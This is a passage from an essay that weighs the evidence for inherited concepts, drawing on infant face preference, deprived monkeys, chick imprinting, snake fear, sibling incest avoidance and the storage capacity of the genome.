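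Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that scalp recordings of electrical activity in babies one to four days old show a response to face-like patterns but not to top-heavy patterns in general, and that naive chicks have no general preference for top-heavy patterns either. Newborns' responses to faces also depend on whether the features are darker than the skin, whether they are symmetrical and what shape the head is. A theory based only on the properties of the eye would need a separate filter for each of these. This makes the simple top-heavy explanation unlikely, although the behavioural results with newborns still conflict. Under either explanation, the baby inherits something that reacts to a pattern of blobs.

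Another objection is that newborns learn fast. In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) showed White babies two to five days old in France pairs of faces, one adult and one newborn. The babies clearly preferred the adult face when both faces were White and upright, but showed no such preference when the faces were Chinese or upside down. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies favoured the kind of face they had seen since birth.

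Each of the three groups had only 21 to 23 babies. The experiment also doesn't test Conspec directly, because adult and newborn faces both have eyes above a mouth. But it means a preference at three days old may have been learned, so the earliest tests matter most.

The earliest tests are on fetuses. In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues shone patterns of light through the mother's abdomen in the last third of pregnancy and watched the fetus by ultrasound. Fetuses turned their heads more towards three lights arranged like a face than towards the same lights inverted. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight* (Ronga and colleagues, 2025) describes this study and reports a similar preference in fetal eye movements. A fetus can't have seen a face, so these results support the case for an inborn face detector. They don't settle it, because it is uncertain what a fetus can see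 of the lights after they pass through its mother's body.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers can't raise a child without faces, but two laboratories have raised monkeys that way, and their results appear to contradict each other.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individuals of either species apart. He next let each monkey see the faces of only one species for a month, after which it could still tell members of that species apart but had great difficulty with the other. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process faces without having seen any, and that experience narrows this ability.

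Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. The monkeys had toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers, and could hear and smell the other monkeys in the room. Macaques normally develop face patches, small areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, over their first five or six months. Brain scans of the three monkeys showed weak, inconsistent face-selective responses or none. The areas for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which the monkeys had seen, were in roughly their normal places.

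The researchers also tracked the monkeys' eyes as they looked at 19 photographs containing both faces and hands. All four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is learned. In their account, a newborn macaque's visual cortex has a map of the visual field but no area set aside for faces. The monkey soon finds that faces are worth looking at and keeps them in the centre of its gaze, so the part of the cortex that serves the centre becomes specialised for them.

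Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that this result does not refute an inborn detector. The missing patches belong to the cortical system that monkeys use to recognise individuals, and a cruder detector could lie beneath the cortex. A brain scan could also miss thinly scattered face-sensitive cells. If the detector directs a young animal's attention to faces so that the cortex can learn about them, a monkey that sees no faces would develop abnormally. They also note that the normally raised monkeys in Arcaro's study were attracted to faces before their face patches had formed, which is what such a detector would produce.

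This explains how Sugita's monkeys could respond to faces even if they had no face patches, but not why they preferred faces while Arcaro's preferred hands. According to Arcaro and colleagues, Sugita's deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces over objects and no statistically significant ability to tell faces apart.

The two tests also compared faces with different things. Sugita used objects, whereas Arcaro's photographs let the monkeys look at hands instead, and hands were the most interesting things these monkeys had known. The monkeys could have kept a weak attraction to faces and still looked more at hands. Arcaro's team also showed the deprived monkeys no faces before they were 90 days old, and an early face detector might have stopped working by then. Arcaro and colleagues respond that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and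 hard to distinguish from learning.

The monkeys alone can't show that a face detector is innate. There is much better evidence that the adult system needs experience to develop. *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* (Sharma and Livingstone, 2025), a conference abstract, reports tests on three deprived monkeys two, three and five years after they had begun to see faces. Only the one with five years' exposure had lost its preference for hands. In all three, cells in the relevant part of the cortex still responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and did not reliably distinguish one monkey's face from another's or a threatening expression from a neutral one.

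### Imprinting in chicks

An experimenter can test a chick on its first day, before a predisposition has had time to fade. Chicks need to stay near the hen for warmth and protection, so they must quickly learn to recognize her. They do this by filial imprinting, forming an attachment to a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching. The object is the hen on a farm, but it can be a plastic cylinder in a laboratory. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough for imprinting.

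Chicks can imprint on a coloured box or cylinder, but they evidently also have some attraction to a stuffed jungle fowl that they don't acquire by imprinting. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments on a small forebrain region, abbreviated IMM, that chicks need in order to imprint. Destroying it wiped out the preferences of chicks that had imprinted on a box or cylinder, but only partly removed the preference of chicks that had imprinted on the fowl. The researchers then took the stuffed fowl apart and presented the pieces in various positions. The attraction came from the head and neck, and later work narrowed it down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak.

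Movement attracts chicks as well. A point-light display shows a moving animal using only a few dots at its joints. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in the dark, which had seen nothing before the display, approached dots that moved like a living animal. They did so whether the dots represented a hen or a cat, a potential predator.

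Naive chicks and human newborns also prefer objects that change speed over objects that move at a constant speed, as *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* notes. In chicks, this preference lasts only a short time. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* found that slow movement, another plausible cue, did not attract naive chicks.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara's team recorded the activity of single brain cells in young chicks that had never seen a face. Some cells responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to an inverted or asymmetrical one. This is the most direct evidence that a brain can contain a face detector before the animal has seen a face, although a chick's brain differs greatly from a human one.

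A chick therefore inherits a set of simple attractions and a readiness to attach itself to whatever it then sees. Chicks form stronger preferences for objects they find attractive from the start, so in a farmyard they nearly always attach themselves to the right hen. None of this requires an inborn concept of a mother, or even of a hen, and a chick with such a concept should not approach something that moves like a cat.

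### Do babies prefer those who help?

Infants may also judge how others behave. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One character, the Helper, pushed it up, and another, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infant both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants who can't yet talk, and have had little chance to be taught, evaluate others by how they treat a third party.

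Other researchers soon offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants might like any character they associate with bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) compared the two explanations and concluded that infants' preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. That would make sense if infants have to understand what the climber wants before they can see an act as help.

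A more serious problem was that other laboratories could not reproduce the preference itself. In a related experiment from 2011, one puppet helped and another hindered a third that was trying to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two failed attempts to replicate this result, the first of which followed the original as faithfully as possible. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

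The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers that formed in 2015 to repeat well-known experiments in many laboratories at once. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants on the hill experiment, and the analysis included 567 of them. The infants were between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. When the characters pushed a climber, 49.34% of the infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

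This doesn't fully refute the claim. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), covers 4,036 infants and a wider range of scenes, including ones about comfort and fairness. It estimates that 64% of infants prefer the kinder character, and it finds no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 study, infants looked longer at the helper in a scene with a ball. The study suggests that the ball scene may work better than the hill scene and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching.

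Still, the meta-analysis also found smaller effects in larger studies, which is common when small early experiments have exaggerated an effect. For the hill experiment, the ManyBabies result deserves more weight because many laboratories ran the same test. Infants may well have some preference for helpers, but it is probably much weaker than the 2007 counts suggested. Even a strong preference in six-month-olds could have been learned over six months with people who help them.

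### Newborn imitation

In the late 1970s Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out her tongue, opened her mouth or pushed out her lips. Babies can't see their own faces, so to copy on purpose they would need an unlearned way to match movements they see to movements they feel. Many psychologists accepted that babies have an inborn mechanism for imitation.

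Later research gave less support to the claim that newborns imitate. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* summarises a review by Elizabeth Ray and Cecilia Heyes, who looked at 37 experiments on 17 gestures and found reliable evidence of imitation for only one, sticking out the tongue. Babies may stick out their tongues whenever they are excited, so a baby excited by seeing an adult do it would seem to be copying. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks old, with 11 different models to copy. The infants produced each gesture about as often after seeing something else as after seeing the gesture itself.

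Meltzoff and others have since reanalysed these data and argued that they do show newborns copying tongue movements. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, filmed 42 newborns up to three days old and reported that they copied finger and head movements too. The question is still open, so researchers can no longer assume that social life starts with imitation.

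### Objects and core knowledge

Spelke's theory of core knowledge is the most ambitious account of what infants start with. She proposes six systems, which represent objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners. Researchers have run the most experiments on the object system. In Spelke's view, infants take an object to be a solid body that holds together, moves along a continuous path and affects other objects only by touching them. Unlike a detector for one particular pattern, these expectations apply to any object, familiar or not.

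Much of the evidence comes from a kind of looking-time experiment that psychologists call violation of expectation. Kunin and colleagues describe a typical one.

1. The infant watches a ball roll along a platform, again and again, until she looks at it much less.
2. In the expected event, she sees a new platform and the ball rolls across it on a new path, supported all the way.
3. In the unexpected event, the ball follows the same new path, but the platform is shorter. The ball rolls off the end and hovers in mid-air.
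4. Half the infants see the expected event first and half see the unexpected one first.

If infants expect unsupported things to fall, they should look longer at the hovering ball. Both events are new to them and the ball takes the same path in both, so the novelty of the path can't explain a difference in looking time.

The two events still can't look identical, and critics have long suspected that some visual detail attracts the infants. In an article by OneNeuro (2024), a Johns Hopkins University neuroscience initiative, Shari Liu, one of Kunin's co-authors, asked whether a floating ball holds babies' attention because it is a new sight or because they expect balls to fall.

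Kunin and colleagues tested the criticism by measuring two effects in 1,899 infants from the 76 experiments, some of which concerned people's goals rather than physics. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event than at the last repetition of the old one, which is the effect of visual novelty. They looked a further 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one. The two effects varied separately, which they should not have done if the second were only a response to visual novelty. Experiments that used full habituation produced a larger response to visual novelty but no larger response to unexpected events, while experiments on older infants produced a smaller response to unexpected events and an unchanged response to novelty.

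This is good evidence that infants do more than react to new sights, though it can't rule out a hidden visual confound in any single experiment. The average effect is modest, at 0.29 of a standard deviation, and may be somewhat inflated, because one of two statistical tests suggested that weak results had gone unpublished. The youngest infants were three months old, so they could have learned that things fall by watching it happen.

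In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks alone, each with a small object that it imprinted on. The chicks got used to following the object when it disappeared behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have hidden the object. The chicks consistently went to that screen. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did just as well.

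A chick that rejects a screen because it is too narrow to hide an object is inferring something about an object it cannot see. None of the other predispositions in chicks or newborns requires such an inference. A newborn who follows three blobs, or a chick that approaches the movements of a cat, is reacting to a cue, much as a person might be frightened by a garden hose that looks like a snake. These cue detectors are well established in chicks and probably exist in human babies too, though fast learning is hard to rule out even in the first week. Representing an unseen object is much closer to having a concept. There is good evidence that human infants can do this, but the best evidence that the ability can develop with so little experience comes from chicks.

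## What exactly is inherited in snake fear and incest avoidance?

Strong reactions to snakes are common but not found in everyone, and many people feel none of the wariness that Brown lists as universal. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (Hoehl, Hellmer et al., 2017) cites surveys in which more than a third of children and adults said they strongly disliked snakes and spiders, and puts the rate of clinical fears at 1–5%.

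If everyone inherits something, it must lead to a fear of snakes in some people but not in others. It could be a fear that is present from birth and fades in people who meet snakes safely, a readiness to learn the fear, or just a tendency to look at snakes.

In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman argued that people inherit a readiness to learn some fears, which he called preparedness. He wanted to explain why people so often develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, and so rarely of hammers or electrical outlets, which are at least as likely to hurt them. On his account, ancestors who quickly learned to fear the older dangers left more descendants. In early tests, experimenters showed adults pictures of snakes or flowers along with electric shocks, then stopped the shocks and measured how long their skin kept reacting to the pictures. The reaction to snakes usually lasted longer,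 although some laboratories could not replicate this. The result is also hard to interpret, because adults have heard about snakes all their lives and a skin reaction may be a sign of attention rather than fear.

### Monkeys that learned from edited films

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are terrified of snakes, but most of those born in the laboratory, which have had no chance to learn about snakes, are not. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that laboratory monkeys quickly developed an intense fear of snakes after watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one, and that they still had it three months later. However, these monkeys might have learned to fear anything that made another monkey panic. The researchers could not test this simply by showing them a monkey that was equally frightened of flowers, because no such monkey existed.

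Cook and Mineka (1989) made one by editing film, a procedure they describe in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*.

1. Each of 22 laboratory monkeys could take a piece of food by reaching over an open transparent box. The box held toy snakes, artificial flowers or plain wooden blocks. The experimenters timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage.
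2. They filmed two other monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or flowers, so that the terror was identical in both versions.
3. One group of observers watched the snake version and another watched the flower version, over 12 sessions.
4. All the observers then took the reaching test again.

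Before the films, neither group hesitated. Afterwards, monkeys that had seen the snake version were slow to reach over toy snakes and showed distress, while those that had seen the flower version reached over flowers as quickly as over wooden blocks.

Flowers differ from snakes in many ways, so Cook and Mineka repeated the experiment on 20 more monkeys with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every film showed both toys, with the filmed monkey terrified of one and calm with the other. Observers that saw terror at the crocodile learned to fear it, but those that saw terror at the rabbit came to fear neither toy, although they had watched just as much terror and seen the crocodile just as often. Seeing a crocodile while generally alarmed is therefore not enough to make observers fear it.

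Cook and Mineka also report a companion experiment in which the filmed toys signalled food. Monkeys learned at about the same rate whether the signal was flowers or toy snakes. If snakes simply attracted more attention, the monkeys should have learned more about them in this experiment too. The advantage of snakes therefore seems to be specific to learning fear, and this is the best evidence that the monkeys inherited more than a tendency to pay attention to snakes.

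The pretest counts against an inherited fear. The laboratory monkeys, aged 4 to 17, reached straight over the toy snakes. Safe encounters with snakes could explain why some people lose an inherited fear, but these monkeys had never had any. Other researchers have recorded reactions to snakes in monkeys with no experience of them, so monkeys may start out with a mild wariness, perhaps stronger towards live snakes than rubber ones, but much weaker than the terror of wild-reared monkeys.

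It is less clear what the monkeys recognised. Cook and Mineka considered whether the monkeys had a complete stored image of each dangerous animal or responded to simple features that people associate with frightening animals, such as sliminess and sudden movement. They thought such features could not easily explain their results, because the toys were dry and did not move. Shape could still explain them. Crocodiles and snakes are both long and low, so a detector for that outline would respond to both without containing anything as specific as a snake. The experiments used too few toys to show which property mattered. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but unlikely ever to have preyed on monkeys. They also admitted that there was little direct evidence of crocodiles preying on rhesus monkeys.

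### What infants do when they see a snake

Psychologists cannot keep children ignorant of snakes until adulthood, so they look for early signs in infants. The most consistent finding concerns attention. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache reported in 2010 that infants of 8 to 14 months turned to pictures of snakes faster than to those of flowers. In an earlier study, they found that infants also tended to associate snakes with a frightened voice, but only when the snakes were moving.

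Hoehl and her colleagues looked for bodily arousal in six-month-olds in Sweden by showing them photographs of animals and flowers and measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal as well as in dim light. They matched each pair of pictures for colour, size and brightness. In the first study, with 16 infants, pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers, but by 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish. The researchers suspected that arousal from the snakes had carried over to the fish because the pictures were mixed together, so they showed snakes to 16 new infants and fish to another 16. This time pupils widened by an average of 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

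This is thin support for an inborn reaction to snakes. The groups were small, and the researchers proposed carry-over after their first comparison had failed. Denzer (2018), a commentary also titled *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, questions the assumption that wide pupils indicate fear. Hoehl and colleagues themselves cite a study in which seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which Cat Thrasher and LoBue showed infants films of snakes and elephants and measured how hard the infants blinked when startled. Frightened people startle more, but the infants startled less while watching the snakes.

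Infants who notice snakes quickly don't behave as if they were afraid. In *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants*, researchers gave babies aged 7 to 15 months plastic jars, some with the pattern of a python or a leopard. The babies poked these jars more than the others, perhaps because they were unsure about them, but showed no fear. Toddlers mostly approach live snakes with interest, according to *The influence of anthropomorphism on children's learning and attitudes toward snakes (2024)*, although some studies describe wariness from about the age of two. *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019) reviewed this evidence and rejected the traditional view that snakes are among the first things infants fear. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, LoBue and Adolph propose that an infant counts as afraid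 only if she shows a negative emotion together with another response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and if the response grows with the threat. By this standard, wide pupils alone aren't enough to show fear.

Even the effect on attention may not be specific to snakes. In *Re-examining our evolutionary propensities toward snakes*, young children showed no bias towards snakes over lizards, and they looked at the lizards sooner. A detector for reptilian shapes might produce this result, and so might a general interest in animals, which would also explain why the Swedish infants reacted to fish.

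Children have many chances to learn the fear from other people. The anthropomorphism study cites work in which preschoolers were less likely to have seen or held snakes than other animals, yet were more afraid of snakes and knew mostly negative things about them. In a small sample of American families looking at a picture book, parents called snakes and spiders "it" more often than "he" or "she", but did not do so for frogs, turtles or lizards. Talk can also reduce the fear. In one study, 89 children aged four to six reported being less afraid after a short factual story about a snake.

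None of this shows whether children learn to fear snakes more easily than other things. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) tried something close to the monkey experiment, showing children aged 6 to 11 pictures of animals and flowers beside frightened faces. The children became more afraid of whatever they saw with the faces, and the increase was mostly similar for snakes and other things. Pictures in a laboratory are much milder than a panicking monkey, and six-year-olds already have attitudes toward snakes, but the result is still a reason not to assume that what holds for rhesus monkeys holds for children.

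### Fear, readiness or attention?

*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) argues that primates have a "fear module" that accounts for both the attention and the learning. This brain system, centred on the amygdala, reacts automatically to ancient dangers, readily learns to fear them and is largely outside conscious control. The core of the theory doesn't include a fixed inherited fear, and the evidence gives little reason to add one.

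The evidence best supports an inherited readiness to learn to fear snakes, mainly because of the monkey experiments. Studies of human infants show only a bias in attention, and it is unclear how specific that bias is to snakes. An attention bias is compatible with a readiness to learn, since a child who tends to look at a snake when an adult screams is more likely to connect the scream with the snake than with the grass around it. But the food experiment indicates that, in monkeys at least, this class of shapes also has some special connection to fear.

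On this reading, Brown's entry is true of most societies because wherever some people have had bad experiences with snakes, others can easily acquire the fear from them. Individuals who never see anyone frightened may never acquire it. Each person would inherit a crude detector and a bias in learning, and these experiments can be explained without an inherited concept of a snake.

### The taboo and the aversion

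Incest looks like a better candidate for an inherited concept, because "sibling" is a relation between people and has no characteristic shape. Nearly every society forbids sex between brothers and sisters. Anthropologists long treated this taboo as the model of a cultural universal, and Brown describes the idea of incest avoidance as an evolutionary rethinking of it. A taboo is a social rule that people can state, teach and enforce, unlike an aversion, which is a feeling one person has about another. Many animals avoid mating with close relatives even though they have no rules against it.

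The biological reason for incest avoidance is inbreeding depression, the poorer survival and health of offspring whose parents are closely related. Suppose a woman carries one copy of a gene variant that is harmless in one copy but fatal in two. Each of her children has a 1/2 chance of carrying it. If her son and daughter have a child together, there is a 1/4 chance that both parents carry the variant and a 1/4 chance that two carriers would both pass it on, so the child has a 1/16 chance of dying from it. If the son instead has a child with an unrelated woman, and one person in 500 carries the variant, the chance is 1/2 × 1/500 × 1/4, or 1 in 4,000. Everyone carries a few such variants, so natural selection should favour a mechanism that steers siblings away from each other.

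In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that people who live closely together as children feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults, and that the incest taboo grew out of this aversion. James Frazer, who wrote *The Golden Bough*, raised what became the standard objection in 1910. He argued that no law forbids people to put their hands in the fire because nobody wants to, so if societies forbid incest, people must be inclined to commit it. Sigmund Freud agreed.

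Frazer's argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often forbid acts that most of them find repellent, such as defiling a corpse, to stop the few who would do them anyway. Westermarck also never said that siblings repel each other simply because they are related. If the aversion depends on growing up together, some siblings will lack it, and a rule could still deter them. Frazer's contribution was to show that the taboo needs its own explanation, since a person who doesn't want to sleep with her own brother has no obvious reason to care whether her neighbour sleeps with his.

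### Unrelated children who grew up together

Siblings normally grow up together and also know that they are siblings, so researchers can't tell from ordinary families whether siblings avoid incest for the reason Westermarck proposed or because of the taboo. Researchers can separate the two explanations by studying two unusual ways of raising children.

Into the twentieth century, many families in northern Taiwan adopted a small girl and raised her with the son she was to marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these marriages with those in which the bride joined her husband's family as an adult, using mostly household registers kept by the Japanese colonial government. Couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced more often. The custom was cheap, and families often treated adopted girls badly, so poverty and resentment may account for part of the difference. Wolf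 replied that the effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before about age three, which resentment does not easily explain.

On Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms), children of about the same age used to live together in a children's house. Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that, of nearly 3,000 marriages among people raised this way, only 14 were between members of the same peer group. None of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. No rule prevented such marriages, and Shepher concluded that children become sexually indifferent to their companions during an early sensitive period.

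Marriages between kibbutz peers may have been rare for reasons other than a lack of desire. The peer groups were small, husbands tend to be older than their wives, and young people left for military service at the age when many of them would meet a partner. In 2009 the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Few described any aversion to their peers, and many remembered being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai attributed the shortage of couples to the pressures of life in a close-knit group. Memories of adolescent feelings are unreliable, though, and the attraction may have been weaker than it would have been towards a stranger. Even so, the kibbutz data are no longer good evidence that childhood companions find each other repulsive. The Taiwanese data are stronger because those couples did marry and the difference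 persisted.

### Two cues to siblinghood

Marriages and births are only rough indications of what people feel. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, measured feelings directly in people with biological siblings as well as step- and adoptive ones. Nobody can perceive genetic relatedness, and a child can't learn from experience which signals go with it, because she would already have to know who her relatives were. The researchers concluded that natural selection must have specified the signals in advance. This argument leaves out the possibility that adults tell children who their siblings are, but they tested that separately.

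They predicted that people use two cues. The more reliable is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, because the baby is then almost certainly a sibling. Only older children can use this cue, since younger children were not yet born when their older siblings were newborns. A younger child must rely instead on how many years the two children live together under their parents' care. According to the theory, the mind combines these cues into a "kinship index", an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person. A higher index increases both the willingness to help that person and the aversion to sex with them.

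In questionnaires, over 600 people reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. They also rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with an opposite-sex sibling. Some ranked how wrong 19 acts were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they did not know. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with years of living together, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

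| Answer | Did not see mother care for the newborn sibling | Saw mother care for the newborn sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Condemning incest between other siblings | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact (rating, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The number of years people had lived with a sibling mattered only if they lacked the better cue, which was having seen their mother with that sibling as a newborn. People who had seen this were about as generous to the sibling and as averse to incest as the theory predicted, however long they had lived together. Without that cue, people needed 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level. If each cue had acted on feelings directly, their effects should have added up. Lieberman and colleagues take the fact that they did not as evidence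 that the mind first combines the cues into one estimate of kinship.

Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum of 12 on the disgust questions, with men averaging 11.1 and women 11.7. People who have learned the taboo will say that incest disgusts them, and a questionnaire can't separate that from the aversion. Scores this high could also hide an effect of years spent living together in the group that had seen the newborn, but this is less likely because scores for helping showed the same pattern and were nowhere near the maximum. The sample for moral judgements was small (74 people), and the difference between the two groups in that sample was not statistically significant.

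A comparison with same-sex siblings is more telling, because the years people had lived with one were almost uncorrelated with their disapproval of incest (−0.01). If the link for opposite-sex siblings arose because children who live together for longer come from stable, traditional families that disapprove of incest, years with a same-sex sibling should have predicted disapproval just as well. Years together were also not associated with harsher judgements of acts unrelated to incest.

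Years of living together predicted people's answers better than their beliefs about whether they were related, which suggests that they weren't merely following what they had been told. Even among people who knew that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, more years together went with more help and more aversion to incest. These findings are all correlational, so some unmeasured part of family life could explain them, but it would have to track the two cues very closely.

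Lieberman and colleagues found no sign of Shepher's early sensitive period. The total years children had lived together predicted the answers better than their age when they began. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken the effect of seeing a newborn with its mother for an effect of early age. That explanation might apply in Taiwan, where a boy could have watched his mother care for an adopted baby who would later become his wife.

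### Errors, and what they leave of the concept "sibling"

The adopted bride in Taiwan and her husband had the cues of siblinghood but were not kin. If people could detect shared genes directly, the couple would have had no difficulty. Siblings who grow up apart should make the opposite error, but the evidence for this is sparser. Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman reported in 2000 that siblings who had spent long periods apart in early childhood were more likely than others to have had intercourse, but no more likely to have engaged in other sexual activity. There are also many accounts of adult siblings who met for the first time and were strongly attracted to each other, but nobody knows how common this is, because people rarely publicise reunions where they felt no attraction. The model allows for further cues, such as smell or facial resemblance, which might correct some of these errors,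 but the 2007 study did not test them.

The mechanism therefore relies on cues, as a newborn's attraction to faces does. It is more elaborate than a face detector, because it keeps a separate estimate for each person and updates it over years. One could call that estimate a representation of kinship, since tracking kinship is apparently its function. But it doesn't contain the idea of having the same parents, and a person can't reason with it, for example to infer that her brother's grandmother is also hers or that a stranger might be her half-sister.

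People can think all these things with a concept of "sibling" that they learn from their language's kinship terms and from what relatives tell them. But a man may know that his adopted sister is not a blood relation and still find the thought of marrying her unpleasant. If an inherited concept of "sibling" controlled the aversion, correcting his belief should change the feeling, but in the 2007 data beliefs had little influence once the researchers accounted for years of living together.

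The incest taboo applies to anyone who falls under the concept of a relative, including siblings who have never met and, in many societies, cousins or in-laws who grew up in another village. Astuti and Bloch describe how in Madagascar it covers even couples who do not know they are related. In Taiwan, by contrast, couples seem to have felt the aversion even when custom required them to marry.

The results on moral judgement suggest how a rule against incest could still grow out of the aversion, and they partly answer Frazer. People who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling condemned incest between strangers more severely, as if they judged the act by imagining it in their own case. In a society where most people grow up with siblings, most would then support a rule against it, including for the few who feel no aversion. They would have to state the rule in kinship terms, which cover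 more people than the aversion does. Lawmakers and priests can extend the rule further for their own reasons, such as property or alliances between families.

This account doesn't make the rule inevitable. Brown notes that the historian Keith Hopkins joined the debate over Westermarck with a 1980 article on brother–sister marriage in Roman Egypt. Surviving census returns list many such marriages among ordinary people, and the couples had children. Some historians suspect that a number of the husbands were adopted sons-in-law. Even then, they would officially have been their wives' brothers, and their society saw nothing wrong with such marriages.

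## Could a genome specify a concept?

Simple inherited cues can explain the evidence on snakes and siblings, but people might still inherit concepts of other things that are harder to study, such as death or a sexual rival. Whether that is possible depends on how much information a genome can hold, and on whether genes can attach a drive to an idea that a person forms only years after birth.

### How much a genome can hold

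The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. Recording which of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells a synapse leads to takes about 36 bits. Doing this for every synapse would take 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 450 terabytes, which is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

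Genes therefore can't contain a wiring list for the human brain. The real shortfall is even larger, because the same genome has to build the rest of the body and the list leaves out the strength of each connection. A very small animal's genome can have room for such a list. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take around 7 kilobytes, and its genome holds about 25 megabytes.

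Human genes can specify a good deal about the brain because a short rule can produce a long pattern. About a million nerve fibres leave each human eye, and a list of their destinations would take up 4.5 megabytes. The genome doesn't need to store that list, because the fibres follow chemical gradients that lead neighbouring points in the eye to connect to neighbouring points in the brain. The same few genes would work for ten thousand fibres or ten million. Researchers have compressed artificial neural networks using a similar principle.

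A crude detector needs hardly any space. If each square on a 16 by 16 grid is either dark or light, a pattern of three dark blobs takes 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A thousand such patterns would fit into 32 kilobytes. These figures leave out the instructions for building cells that compare the pattern with what the eye sees, but storage is clearly not the obstacle to inheriting such detectors. The genome's limited capacity rules out an inherited copy of everything an adult knows, but it doesn't settle whether people inherit any particular concept.

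### Do drives need concepts?

In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue that people must inherit concepts because they inherit motives. Earlier nativists had mostly argued from what people know. Noam Chomsky, for example, held that children hear too little speech to work out its grammar by general learning alone. His opponents could hope that someone would discover a better general learner, since the patterns of grammar seem to be in the speech children hear. Tooby and colleagues looked for something people acquire that can't be observed.

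They found it in David Hume's principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Their argument goes as follows.

1. Value is not a property of things that the senses could detect. The same man is one woman's husband and another's father, sexually attractive to one and the opposite to the other.
2. Learning what the world is like therefore can't teach an animal what to want, unless it already wants something.
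3. Animals do want things, and these are largely things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Some of their wants must be unlearned.
4. A want needs an object. Natural selection could make people prefer snakes to be far away only by giving them some way to recognise snakes.
5. People therefore inherit concepts of the things that their unlearned wants concern.

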